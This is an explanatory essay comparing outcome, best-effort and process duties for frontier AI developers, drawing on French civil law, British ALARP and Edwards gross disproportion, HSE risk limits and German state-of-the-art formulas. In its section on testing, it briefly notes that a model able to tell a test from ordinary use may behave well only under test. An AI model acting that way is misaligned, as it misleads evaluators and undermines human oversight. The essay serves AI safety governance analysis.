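# Safety outcomes turned into duties of effort: reasonable practicability, state of the art and reasonable care in frontier AI

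## Duties to achieve a result and duties to make an effort

A safety rule can require a company to achieve a result, such as keeping the yearly chance of a fatal accident below a stated number. Or it can require only effort, such as taking the precautions a careful company would take or assessing the danger in writing. Most regulated industries work under some mixture of the two. The choice has become pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms regulators most want to prevent, such as mass-casualty attacks or loss of control over a model, would be catastrophic, and nobody can yet show that their probability is low.

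When nobody can show that a result has been achieved, the people who write and apply rules often convert the duty to achieve it into a duty to try or to follow a procedure. Legislators can make this conversion openly by amending the text, and courts can make it by reinterpreting the existing words. Companies do it with their own promises, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it replaced commitments to pause with goals and risk reports. How much the public loses depends on the details of the new duty, which differ even between similar-sounding formulas such as "reasonable care" and the British "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

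### One requirement written three ways

Duties differ in what counts as a breach. A company breaches an outcome duty when it fails to achieve a stated result, however hard it tried. It breaches a best-effort duty when it does less than it could or should have done, whatever the result. It breaches a process duty when it skips a specified step, such as assessing a risk, recording the assessment or publishing it. A rule meant to prevent a model from enabling mass casualties can take any of these forms.

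| Duty | The requirement as a legislator might write it | What breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The developer shall keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. | The probability is higher. |
| Best-effort | The developer shall take every precaution that a reasonable developer would take to prevent the model from enabling mass casualties. | The developer left out such a precaution, even if nobody came to harm. |
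| Process | Before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could enable mass casualties, record the assessment and publish a summary. | The assessment, record or summary is missing, even if the model is harmless. |

The figure in the outcome duty comes from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to illustrate where unacceptable risk might begin. An outcome duty can also attach to the harm itself, so that the developer is in breach only once people have died. That version is weak for rare catastrophes. A developer running a 1 in 100 yearly risk would, on average, go 99 years in 100 without a breach, and in the remaining year no fine would come near the loss. A limit on the risk applies from the first day, but somebody has to measure the risk.

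A developer that assesses and records a danger properly but takes poor precautions against it meets its process duty and breaches its best-effort duty. The two duties are easy to confuse because a careful developer would assess and record the danger anyway.

### Where the distinction comes from

French and Belgian lawyers call a duty to achieve a result an *obligation de résultat* and a duty to make an effort an *obligation de moyens*, or obligation of means. *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (Colson, 2024) traces the distinction to the French jurist René Demogue, who set it out in 1925. Scholars then used it to resolve a contradiction in the Napoleonic Code. One article let a debtor escape liability by showing diligence, while another let him escape only by proving an outside cause for which he was not responsible. Scholars applied the first article to duties of means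 and the second to duties of result. Belgium has since defined both duties in its Civil Code, in a book that took effect in January 2023.

In practice, the two duties differ largely in who has to prove what. Under a duty of means, the injured party must prove that the other side did not take the care a prudent and reasonable person would have taken. Under a duty of result, the injured party need only prove that the result was not achieved. The court then presumes fault unless the other side proves *force majeure*, an outside event that excuses the failure. Colson also lists intermediate grades, such as an "attenuated" duty of result, under which the injured party's burden is the same but the other side can avoid liability by proving that it committed no fault.

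Where neither the legislator nor the parties have settled which duty applies, courts weigh several factors, above all how uncertain the result is. A doctor has only a duty of means to cure the patient, because no cure is certain, but has a duty of result to operate on the correct knee. Similarly, a lawyer promises to meet the deadlines but not to win the case. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, likewise lists the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result among the factors that separate a "duty to achieve a specific result" from a "duty of best efforts". Other criteria in Colson's list favour a duty of result, which courts find more readily when failure would cause bodily injury or when the person protected plays a passive part, as a passenger does. Applied by analogy to AI-enabled mass killing, these criteria conflict. Prevention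 is uncertain, which favours a duty of means, but the people at risk are passive and could lose their lives, which favours a duty of result.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, drew a similar distinction in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). It held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm is an obligation of conduct. A state cannot be required to succeed in every circumstance, so it must instead use all means reasonably available to it. The court applied the same reasoning to the climate plans that each party to the Paris Agreement files. A party need not guarantee that it will meet its plan, but it must make its best efforts to do so, using measures reasonably capable of achieving the plan.

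The court said that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are more onerous as such, and it called the standard of diligence for the climate "stringent" because the threat is serious. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a commentary on the opinion, stresses that diligence is objective, so a state cannot decide for itself how much is enough, and the standard can rise as scientific knowledge improves. The court also required the plans, taken together, to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

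The ICJ classed the duty to prepare and communicate a climate plan as both procedural and an obligation of result, since a state that files nothing is in breach whatever its reasons. But the court added that filing a plan is not enough, because its content also counts towards compliance. A process duty can therefore strictly require a document and still leave open whether anyone examines what is in it.

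### A conversion from start to finish: the French employer

On 28 February 2002 the Cour de cassation (2002), France's highest court for civil and labour cases, decided a group of asbestos claims. In the leading case, a man who had worked for the brake-lining maker Ferodo in the 1950s and 1960s fell ill in 1997 with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The court held that the employment contract binds the employer to an *obligation de sécurité de résultat*, a duty to achieve the worker's safety. In April 2002 the Cour de cassation (2002) applied the same wording to accidents at work.

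Even at its strictest, the French rule treated a breach as "inexcusable fault", which entitles the victim to extra compensation, only if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and had not taken the necessary measures. Ferodo's successor argued that no employer could have known of the danger before asbestos rules appeared in 1976, and lost. But in another of the February cases, the company had used asbestos only in heat-protection parts and the worker had not handled it directly. The Cour de cassation accepted that, given the science of the time, the employer might not have known of the danger, and upheld the finding of no inexcusable fault.

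Later rulings extended the duty. According to the consultancy note *L'employeur est responsable de la santé de ses salariés* (2021), the court found in a 2010 passive smoking case that an employer had breached the duty by exposing a worker to a known risk without suitable protection, although the exposure had no proven effect on the worker's health.

On 25 November 2015, the Cour de cassation (2015) loosened the employer's duty of safety, holding that an employer does not breach it if it proves that it took all the prevention measures listed in two articles of the Labour Code. The case concerned an Air France purser who had been in New York on 11 September 2001 and had a panic attack in April 2006 on his way to join a flight. He sued the airline for breach of the duty, arguing that it had offered no psychological follow-up in the weeks after the 2001 attacks and had left post-traumatic stress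 out of its written risk assessment. Air France had medical staff on hand day and night to meet the returning crew and refer them to psychiatrists where needed, and doctors had passed the purser as fit at four examinations between 2002 and 2005. The lower court had also found that his medical evidence, dated 2008, had no link to the 2001 attacks. The case is therefore a weaker test of the new rule, because Air France might have won on causation alone.

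The judges kept the phrase *obligation de sécurité de résultat* but changed what counted as a breach. The 2021 consultancy note calls this a move to a reinforced duty of means. *L'obligation de sécurité de résultat*, by the law firm CMS, describes a correction of excesses since 2002 that would encourage prevention. *Santé et sécurité des salariés*, by the law firm Soulier Avocats, reads two rulings on company reorganisations as meaning that the employer achieves the "result" by preventing the risk sufficiently, a reading that also fits Air France. On that reading, the result is no longer a worker who stays healthy but a complete set of measures. The burden of proof did not move to the employee, however, so an employer with no evidence of its precautions would still lose. On Colson's scale, the new rule therefore looks closest to the attenuated duty of result.

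### Why nobody can show the result for frontier AI

French courts could have kept a strict duty of result, because a judge can establish whether a worker fell ill. Compliance with a limit on catastrophic risk cannot be observed in the same way. Suppose a regulator adopted a limit of 1 in 10 million per year and required proof from experience alone. If a system has run for *n* years without a catastrophe, and the years are alike and independent, the data rule out (at 95% confidence) only yearly probabilities above roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the system meets the limit would therefore take about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. Developers replace their models long before that, and each replacement makes the earlier record weaker evidence of safety.

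Industries with rare accidents estimate their risks by calculation. Nuclear engineers draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and event trees, which follow each initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. They then assign probabilities to the branches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the equivalent for frontier AI as nascent. Researchers have made some progress on cyberattacks by breaking an attack into steps and estimating how much AI helps at each, and one group has applied the method to nine risk models. For loss of control, however, there are no relevant historical data. Analysts can ask experts for estimates instead, but the limits of this approach for frontier AI have been little studied. A single number produced this way can also look more precise than the evidence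 justifies.

Testing the model fills only part of the gap. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find, and developers or users may improve the model's abilities after the assessment. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour under test is weak evidence of how it would behave outside it. The usual answer to such doubts is a safety margin, which the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out, and that they mostly decide whether a risk is acceptable based on what the model can do, without estimating the risk itself.

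Honest and careless developers would both struggle to prove that the risk is low, though this does not mean that it is high. This difficulty makes a strict outcome duty hard to enforce fairly and makes converting it into a duty of effort attractive to everyone involved.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Developers have so far put most of their effort into safety frameworks, which are companies' own published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks across all their frontier models. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, sets thresholds for them, and lists the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses one. Buhl and colleagues report that by late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so.

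A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. In the industries where safety cases began, such as energy and transport, assurance used to mean following set design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that these rules made companies think about safety as a whole. A safety case has to state its objective, argument and evidence, and the conditions under which it holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

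Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue for an outcome. A developer that shows only that it tested its model with the best available techniques, or followed its safety framework, has described a process. It must also explain why a model that stays within the framework poses no unacceptable risk. In principle, this requirement keeps a safety case from becoming a duty of effort, but developers may lack the evidence to meet it. For models with modest abilities, a developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried. That argument fails for much more capable models, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure their safety reliably. Critics of safety cases in older industries add that a poor one, badly reviewed, can give false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence either way on how well safety cases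 work.

### The test case and four questions

If a frontier developer has applied and recorded every known safeguard, but its own staff still put the chance of an accident that kills a million people at 1 in 100 per year, may it proceed?

That residual risk, the risk left after all the safeguards, amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Its probability, 1 in 100, is 100,000 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million, and the accident would be a thousand times larger than the smallest one that limit covers. An outcome duty with any such limit forbids the developer to go on. A bare process duty allows it, since the records are complete. Under a best-effort duty, the answer depends on whether holding the model back is one of the efforts that the law can demand. If it is, the developer has not yet done everything it could, but if the duty covers only safeguards on a model that the company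 has already chosen to release, the developer has complied. The staff's estimate is uncertain, and the true figure may be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, so the law must also specify who bears that uncertainty.

Four questions bring out how any given duty would treat this developer:

1. Is there an upper limit, a level of risk above which the activity must stop however much effort the company has made? The Air France ruling contains none. The ICJ's 1.5 °C goal is a limit of a kind, but it binds states collectively and leaves each one's share to be worked out.
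2. Who judges whether the effort was enough? It may be a court after the harm, a regulator before release, or the company itself. Outside review does not always amount to independent judgement: Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.
3. Who must prove it? Under an ordinary duty of means the injured party carries the burden, and for a frontier model most of the evidence sits inside the company. After Air France the employer carried it, and in a safety case the developer does.
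4. Where does the benchmark come from? French judges took theirs from a list in the Labour Code, and the ICJ drew on climate science and the treaties. If the benchmark is what a reasonable developer would do, and only a handful of companies train frontier models, then those companies' own habits can end up setting the standard by which courts judge them.

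## As low as reasonably practicable

Almost every British workplace, from offices to nuclear power stations, operates under the same best-effort duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have a similar duty under the Act towards members of the public whom their work puts at risk. Risk specialists usually call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of the Act, treats the two phrases as equivalent except in formal legal drafting.

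The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes such duties as goal-based. Legislators state the goal in terms of reasonableness and usually let the company choose its method, whereas a prescriptive duty may set a number, such as a radiation dose, or a step the company must take. The Act already covers AI that employers use at work, as HSE (2026) recorded in the minutes of its January board meeting. Courts do not appear to have decided whether the duty to the public would cover a frontier developer whose model helps a stranger to kill people. For now, ALARP matters to frontier AI mainly as a template that legislators could copy.

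### Edwards and gross disproportion

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision about a miner's death. In the passage reproduced in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new inspectors, the court sets the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The mine owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

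In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure when the benefits exceed the costs. Under Edwards, it must also adopt measures whose costs exceed their benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but a company would plainly have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

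HSE compares costs with lives by putting a money value on preventing a death. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE makes its decisions, gives a value of about £1 million, or twice that for deaths from cancer. The value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

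A measure's disproportion factor is its cost per death prevented, divided by this value. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an instruction to inspectors of hazardous industries, the threshold for gross disproportion was at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that were already very low, and at least 10 for risks at the edge of what HSE tolerates. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from a government-commissioned taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, reports that the nuclear industry also uses factors from 1 to 10.

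HSE counts only the costs that a safety measure unavoidably causes, subtracts savings such as avoided property damage, and ignores whether the company can afford the net cost. A start-up and a technology giant running the same risk would therefore have to take the same precautions.

The legal standing of the gross disproportion test is less secure than its long use suggests. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording (paragraph 84, according to the law firm Burges Salmon). Lawyers disagree on whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton's taskforce recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end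 of 2026. HSE (2025) is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

### Three regions of risk

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk, so a company may leave even an enormous risk in place if reducing it would cost vastly more. HSE set limits in a policy framework that it developed for nuclear power stations and extended to all industries in 2001. The framework divides risks into three regions according to a person's yearly chance of being killed.

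| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules the activity out unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The activity may continue if the company keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
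| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE does not usually press for more, though the legal duty remains |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society will live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. HSE added a different kind of criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

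These limits are weaker than they look. The Act contains only the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. The three regions are policy, and HSE describes them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. HSE also says that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

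Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in putting numbers on the regions, but they still judge operators partly by effort. ONR sets nine targets, each with an upper level, but only two of these levels are legal limits, both on radiation dose. A plant that exceeds one of the others may keep running if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk soon, although ONR will consider shutting it down.

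### Good practice as a floor

HSE expects every company to meet relevant good practice, whatever the company's own estimate of the risk. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law. These include its approved codes and guidance, and sometimes technical bodies' standards or established industry practice. In most workplaces, meeting these standards is enough. Where one accident could kill many people, good practice may not cover every hazard, and the company must look for further measures.

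When a few companies exceed good practice, HSE tells inspectors not to enforce the higher standard on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. In an industry with only a handful of frontier developers, this rule would stop one unusually careful developer from setting the legal standard. A group of careless developers could not lower it either, provided that the regulator had the expertise to judge their methods for itself. Where a new technology has no established good practice of its own, HSE expects the company to follow any existing practice that applies and then compare the remaining risk, from first principles, with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

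HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on sites with major accident hazards, reduced this comparison to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator lists every further measure it could take, then answers the second question for each. It must adopt any reasonable measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The 2003 guidance contains the same two steps in different words, so they do not depend on the withdrawn circular.

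### Two stricter duties and how ALARP survived them

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which cover sites such as large chemical works, require operators to "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. Read literally, this would require an operator to close a plant if nothing less would prevent an accident. HSE told its inspectors to treat the wording as equivalent to ALARP, so a measure is no longer "necessary" once its cost is grossly disproportionate. The guidance changed the test for breach but not the wording, as the Air France ruling did, though here the regulator made the change for its own inspectors. The earlier HSE instruction on hazardous industries equated the two in the other direction, treating risks to people as ALARP once all necessary measures were in place.

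The European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work gives employers "a duty to ensure the safety and health of workers". During negotiations, Britain and Ireland asked for a "reasonably practicable" qualification. The Council's working party refused, but Britain kept the phrase in its own Act. In 2005 the European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that an employer must answer for any harm at work, except in the rare circumstances where the directive lets governments limit responsibility. The Commission added that weighing safety against cost conflicted with the directive's preamble, under which safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". Britain replied that the directive did not impose a duty of result, and described its own system as automatic criminal liability with a narrow defence.

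In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice held that the directive does not require liability without fault. It then considered how much safety an employer has to provide. The Commission had already conceded that no employer must guarantee a workplace free of risk, and that an employer might assess some risks as too small to need any measures. After these concessions, the Commission could not explain precisely what the directive required beyond the British standard. It lost because it bears the burden of proof in this kind of action and had not proved its case. The British wording therefore survived, but the court never held that ALARP fully satisfies the directive.

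### Who must prove what

In a British criminal court, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Breaching the duty is a crime even if nobody is hurt. A Court of Appeal judgment gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison, a fine, or both.

*R v Chargot* (2008) settled what the prosecution must prove first. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* traces the case to the death in 2003 of Shaun Riley, a Chargot employee who was driving a dumper truck. The company's appeal reached the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. According to *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the prosecution need only prove that the employer did not achieve the result the Act describes. It must give fair notice of its case but need not identify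 the precaution the employer missed. The legal database Casemine adds that proof of a material risk is enough, and that the Lords found the reversed burden compatible with the presumption of innocence.

After Chargot, the British duty is best described as a duty of result with a defence of effort, similar to the attenuated duty of result in French law. The British duty can apply before any accident, because courts have held that "risk" in the Act's duty to the public means a possibility of danger. If a developer subject to this duty had itself recorded a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a mass-casualty accident, its records would provide most of the prosecution's case. The developer would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

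This burden is the main reason ALARP requires more than paperwork. Separate regulations require employers to assess their risks, but a company with perfect assessments is still guilty if it left out a reasonably practicable measure. Even with the burden reversed, prosecutors may not want to rely on the minimum they have to prove. A Court of Appeal judgment at The National Archives records a prosecution over a death at a set of powered gates, in which prosecutors pointed to the death itself but also alleged breaches of regulations, European norms and British standards.

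The nuclear industry's complaints suggest that the pressure is real. Fingleton's taskforce argues that safeguards keep accumulating under ALARP because companies often find it easier to add one than to contest an inspector's doubts. In one of its examples, a company seeking approval for a reactor design added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The taskforce set out to make nuclear power cheaper and faster to build, so it had reason to look for cases of excess. But its examples still show that a duty of effort changed physical designs in an industry where companies need a regulator's approval.

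### Pricing a safeguard in the test case

The ceiling on what a company must spend on a measure can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the yearly probability of an accident, *N* the number of people it would kill, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. With *V* as the value of preventing a death and *F* as the disproportion factor, the company must spend up to

*F* × *V* × *r* × *p* × *N* per year.

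Suppose the developer in the test case learns of a safeguard that would halve its 1 in 100 yearly risk of an accident killing a million people. The safeguard would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death, roughly HSE's 2001 figure after inflation, the benefit is £10 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could call the cost grossly disproportionate only if it exceeded £100 billion a year.

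| Estimated yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Most the developer must spend each year to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | £1 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | £100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | £10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | £10 million |

The accident and the safeguard are the same in every row, so whoever estimates the probability determines the duty. Chemical engineers estimate probabilities partly from records of how often components fail, but HSE still warned its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The developer's staff put the risk at 1 in 100 but would not be surprised by 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so what their employer owes could vary a hundredfold. Their employer also saves money if they choose the lowest number. The estimate that the safeguard would halve the risk is just as hard to check.

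A low estimate of risk can reduce the required spending in two ways, because the disproportion factor also falls with the level of risk. A developer that persuaded the regulator that its risk was close to broadly acceptable could use a factor of 1, which would reduce the figure in the last row to £1 million.

HSE's guidance partly guards against this. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE's stated procedure is to assume it will happen and focus on the consequences. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. In its instruction to inspectors of hazardous industries, it invoked the precautionary principle for cases where there was good reason to believe serious harm might occur and the science was too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost.

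Taken literally, the assumption that the accident will happen would raise the ceiling in the test case to £10 trillion, and almost no safeguard would be too expensive. HSE does not go that far in practice. It asked for measures that were reasonable on their face, so the decision depends on engineering judgement instead of the probability. That judgement protects the public only if the regulator knows enough to challenge the company's list of measures. A developer could also dispute whether there was good reason to fear serious harm, and experts still disagree about whether there is for risks such as loss of control over a model.

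Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose ALARP for frontier AI partly to avoid such extremes. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear infinite in a conventional risk assessment. They argue that ALARP eases this difficulty because the "risk owner", the person or company responsible for the risk, may deploy the system once further risk reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

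The Edwards scales do not obviously provide this relief. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a developer would have to spend up to £160 billion a year to remove that risk. ALARP permits deployment only if the probability is lower, the remaining measures cost more than that, or no further measures exist. In the last case, a developer could comply even with a very high residual risk.

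### What the upper limits would do

The developer in the test case has no further safeguard to add until somebody invents one. HSE told inspectors of hazardous industries that if neither they nor the operator could identify a further reasonable measure, the risks were ALARP. Leaving aside the option of holding the model back, the developer would comply under that instruction even at 10,000 expected deaths a year, and only an upper limit on risk could stop it.

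HSE's limit on individual risk would allow a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people. A million deaths among 8 billion people give each person a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying if the accident happens, and so a yearly risk of about 1 in 800,000. That is about 80 times below the limit for the public and close to HSE's estimate of the risk of being killed by electricity. The limit caps the risk to each person and takes no account of how many people are exposed. Even an accident that killed everyone on Earth would satisfy it at a yearly probability of just under 1 in 10,000, which is close to 800,000 expected deaths a year.

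The result would change if the developer knew where the harm would occur. HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people in fixed relations to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. If the accident could affect only one country of 10 million people, each resident's yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public.

The criterion for multiple deaths leads to the opposite conclusion. Its limit for an accident killing 50 people is a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. The withdrawn COMAH circular applied the same product of frequency and deaths to larger accidents, so an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. On this basis, HSE would tolerate an accident killing a million people only if its expected frequency were no more than about once in 100 million years. The test case exceeds that limit by a factor of a million,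 and even the bottom row of the table, where the developer has to spend only £10 million to halve the risk, exceeds it by a factor of 100.

HSE wrote the criterion for single industrial sites, not for frontier models. It warned that the criterion may not be valid for risks as different as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and *Reducing risks, protecting people* leaves the extension to larger accidents to other work. Extending the criterion in a straight line is also a choice, since a steeper line would reflect a special aversion to very large accidents and make the limit stricter. At 1,000 deaths the straight line allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times looser than the illustrative limit that Buhl and colleagues suggested for frontier AI. But the test case would fail even a criterion 1,000 times more lenient.

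The more serious weakness is enforcement. According to the withdrawn circular, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks of many deaths at once that leave each individual's risk low. Operators were to take low-cost measures voluntarily in the short term. HSE therefore did not, at least at that time, enforce the limit that would catch the test case.

HSE can also place a risk in the unacceptable region without estimating its probability. It will consider a ban when a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody can find reasonable measures they trust to work, or when nothing can allay society's concerns about it. It also accepts that some consequences are too extreme to allow, "however small the likelihood". A frontier model whose developer has tried every safeguard and still expects a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe seems to fit this description.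 But HSE has seldom used this power, and for two of its examples, lead glazes in pottery and the potent carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, it pointed to good alternatives already in use. Frontier developers would say that their models have no such substitute.

### Whether "do not train it" counts as a measure

If no upper limit applies, the developer has to hold the model back only if doing so counts as one of the measures it could take. Much of the law's hierarchy of precautions suggests that it does. The 1989 directive lists "avoiding risks" first among its principles of prevention, which also include replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous. British rules on hazardous substances begin with avoiding the substance. The Edwards test has no exception for giving up an activity, since lost income can count as a sacrifice in money.

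On this reading, the test is severe. Not training the model would prevent all 10,000 expected deaths a year, a benefit of £20 billion at £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to prove that not training the model would cost more than £200 billion a year.

In HSE's framework, however, the upper limit on risk determines whether an activity may happen at all, and ALARP governs how a company carries it out. The withdrawn circular observed that an operator could nearly always do something more "without shutting the plant down completely", which implies that shutdown is not one of the measures ordinarily considered. HSE also tells new inspectors that an activity can remain risky after its risks are ALARP, because only stopping it would eliminate them. A frontier developer would have good grounds to argue that its duty covers the safeguards on a model,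 and that whether to build the model is for government to decide.

A developer usually has options short of abandoning a project. It can delay training, train a smaller model, remove dangerous material from the training data or give access only to vetted users. Each of these is easier to recognise as a safety measure than abandoning the project, and each has a cost that a court could weigh. Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on deployment, and they want developers to examine the dangers of a new model architecture before building it. They note that the first line of defence in safety engineering is to eliminate the hazard.

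Under the approach Feakins and colleagues describe, the risk owner chooses whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. In British law, a company also makes that choice first, but a regulator or court can overrule it. A developer that voluntarily adopted the language of ALARP, without a regulator or a reversed burden of proof, would be the only judge of whether it had done enough. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already taken, as investigators found with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

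HSE's approach leaves little room for a developer to argue that holding back would be pointless because a competitor would train a similar model. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists already. A railway operator that raises its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because an employer is responsible only for the risks in its own undertaking that it can control. By the same reasoning, a developer could not offset the risk from its own model against a risk that its rivals control. HSE considers such wider effects a matter for government.

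It is harder to say whether the test counts the public's loss of the model's benefits. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* notes that ALARP does not explicitly include wider social benefits, though regulators have sometimes relied on the word "trouble" in Edwards to consider them when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep running. The taskforce wanted the law to consider whether a safety measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". A frontier AI law with that clause would let a developer argue that society needs the model, and the more valuable the model appeared, the more risk the developer could justify. Without the clause, the developer would have to rely on its own losses.

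## State of the art

ALARP compares a safeguard with its cost. Many German and European Union (EU) laws instead compare it with the best safeguards available at the time, usually called the "state of the art". Using this term lets legislators avoid writing technical details that would soon be out of date. But it leaves open how established a method must be before companies have to use it, and what should happen when even the best method leaves too much risk. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, Schmitz finds the term across EU technology law, including the rules on data protection and cybersecurity, but no standard legal definition.

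### Three German formulas

German safety law has three versions of the state-of-the-art standard, each stricter than the last. The definitions below follow Marburger's 1981 lecture on how German law treats technical risk, *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, and Schmitz's account of the strictest version.

| Formula | What the company must use | A safeguard that has worked only in trials |
|---|---|---|
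| Generally accepted rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) | Methods that practitioners have tried and found reliable | Optional |
| State of technology (*Stand der Technik*) | Especially effective methods based on the latest knowledge, once trials have shown that they suit practical use | Compulsory if the trials are convincing |
| State of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) | Every precaution that the latest established science shows to be necessary | Compulsory if science shows it to be necessary, as is a necessary precaution that nobody has built yet |

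English texts usually translate the middle formula as "state of the art". The German environment ministry also uses the phrase to translate the strictest formula, so the English phrase alone does not show which duty a company has.

A safeguard tends to begin as a research finding, become state of technology around the time it reaches the market, and become an accepted rule once most practitioners have adopted it. Schmitz notes that the boundaries between these stages are hard to draw, so authorities and courts have to take sides in disputes between engineers.

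The formulas also differ in whose opinion counts. For accepted rules, a court can ask what most practitioners think. Under the strictest formula, a dissenting scientist's findings count in principle as much as the prevailing view. Marburger limits this to hypotheses tested by experiment. He argues that if untested theories counted, the strictest formula could let in more error, and so more risk, than the two less strict ones.

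### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium fuel, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology made necessary. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

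In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the provision. It reasoned that rigid safety rules would hold back both technical progress and the protection of the public, whereas an open formula obliges the authorities to keep up with science. The court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

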